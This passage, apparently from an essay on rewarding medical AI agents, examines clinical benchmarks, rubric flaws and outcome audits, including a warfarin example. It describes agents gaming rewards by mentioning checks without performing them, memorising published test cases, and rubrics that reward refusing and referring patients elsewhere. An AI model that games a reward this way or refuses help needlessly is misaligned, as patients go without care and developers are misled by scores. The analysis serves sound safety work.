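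Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Gringras cites 76.6% from an earlier version of the study, but that figure covers errors of every severity.

These figures are shares of rubric errors, not of injured patients. Wu and colleagues say that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Asking general-purpose models for complete recommendations improved their scores, so some omissions were probably due to incomplete answers rather than missing knowledge.

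Training on such a rubric could reward an agent for mentioning a check without doing it. Suppose a case has two essential actions weighted 24 each and two weighted 8 each, for a total of 64. An agent that recommends one of each covers 32, or 50%. Adding "check for drug interactions" could gain it another 24 and bring it to 88%. This sentence may help when the agent is advising a doctor, who can act on it. But an agent that is writing the prescription itself should have checked for interactions instead of only recommending it.

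NOHARM deducts points for harmful recommendations, which limits how much an agent can gain by listing everything. Correcting for long answers hardly changed the ranking of the models, but nobody had trained those models to raise this score. Wu and colleagues trained one small model to memorise the published cases. It scored almost perfectly on those but not on the unpublished ones, so a developer should hold some cases back.

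A badly written rubric can also make a competent judge miss omissions. In IatroBench, one model graded answers using a detailed protocol and another used a shorter rubric. Of 551 answers in which the first found a harmful omission, the second found none in 477 (86.6%). Gringras blames the rubric, since two physicians who used it agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other. The rubric gave little or no penalty to an answer that refused to help but referred the patient elsewhere, so a reward based on it would teach an agent to give such answers.

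A judge that sees the whole conversation can catch some false notes. In the psychiatric study, raters found invented details in 5 of 60 consultations with the original model and 1 of 60 with the trained one, including notes about symptoms nobody had discussed. But they could compare the notes only with what the agent had asked aloud. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the agent's output can't stop it from omitting something, because an omission produces no harmful text to block.

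### Using outcomes to audit the reward

None of these scores shows that patients are better off. To find that out, a developer has to look at outcomes, but can use them to judge the reward rather than each decision. The developer can train one version of the agent with the process reward and one without, then have both treat comparable patients, preferably assigned at random. If the rewarded version scores much better on checks but its patients do no better, the reward is probably wrong.

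Comparing two versions by their rates of serious harm takes far less information than training on outcomes, because the data only have to show which version has the lower rate. Detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.4% takes about 70,000 encounters per version. A health system with ten million encounters a year would have enough for both versions in about five days, but would then have to wait for the outcomes.

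The developer can also test the weight given to a single check. In the warfarin example, the developer expects 16 bleeds per 10,000 patients within 14 days if the agent skips the check and 10 if it makes it. With 60,000 such patients per version, that means 96 bleeds without the reward and 60 with it, a reduction of 36. Suppose the actual numbers are 96 and 94. The difference is 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 more bleeds to 29 fewer, so the expected reduction is very unlikely to be real. The agent may be writing about the interaction without acting on it, or pharmacists may already be catching the dangerous prescriptions. In either case, the developer should remove the 0.0144 reward for this check until someone finds out why bleeds didn't fall as expected.

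Such a narrow audit takes time. If one encounter in 200 involves a patient on warfarin who needs an antibiotic, the same health system would need more than two years to collect 120,000 such encounters. The developer will have replaced the agent by then, but could continue the comparison by training two copies of each new version, one with the reward and one without. For rarer hazards this won't work, and the developer has to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

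An audit has to count the harms that a reward might cause, such as delayed antibiotics, as well as those it should prevent. Both versions being compared need equally thorough follow-up to avoid surveillance bias. If the developer audits 20 versions and keeps the one with the fewest harms, its low count may be partly due to luck, so that version needs a second test on new patients.

| Design | Speed of feedback | Main cost | Resistance to gaming | Link to real harm |
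|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-weighted process reward | Immediate, once the weights exist | Good population data | Low, unless something else confirms the check | Strong, if the harm rates are sound |
| Seeded cases | Immediate | A realistic simulator | Moderate, since habits can pass | Indirect |
| Paired cases | Immediate, after several runs | Careful editing by clinicians | High against empty words, lower against memorised rules | Indirect |
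| Step scores and rubrics | Immediate | Expert ratings | Low, since words can be enough | Based on expert opinion |
| Outcome audit | Weeks to years | Many patients and thorough follow-up | High against empty words, lower against avoiding risky patients | Direct |

The designs work better together. A developer could give the 0.0144 reward only when an agent handles both members of a warfarin pair correctly, and then audit bleeding among real patients. The audit is the only one of the five designs that can detect harm from a hazard nobody thought to list. Such harm would appear as an unexplained rise in bad outcomes, and someone would have to read the charts to find the cause before a developer could write a seeded case for it.
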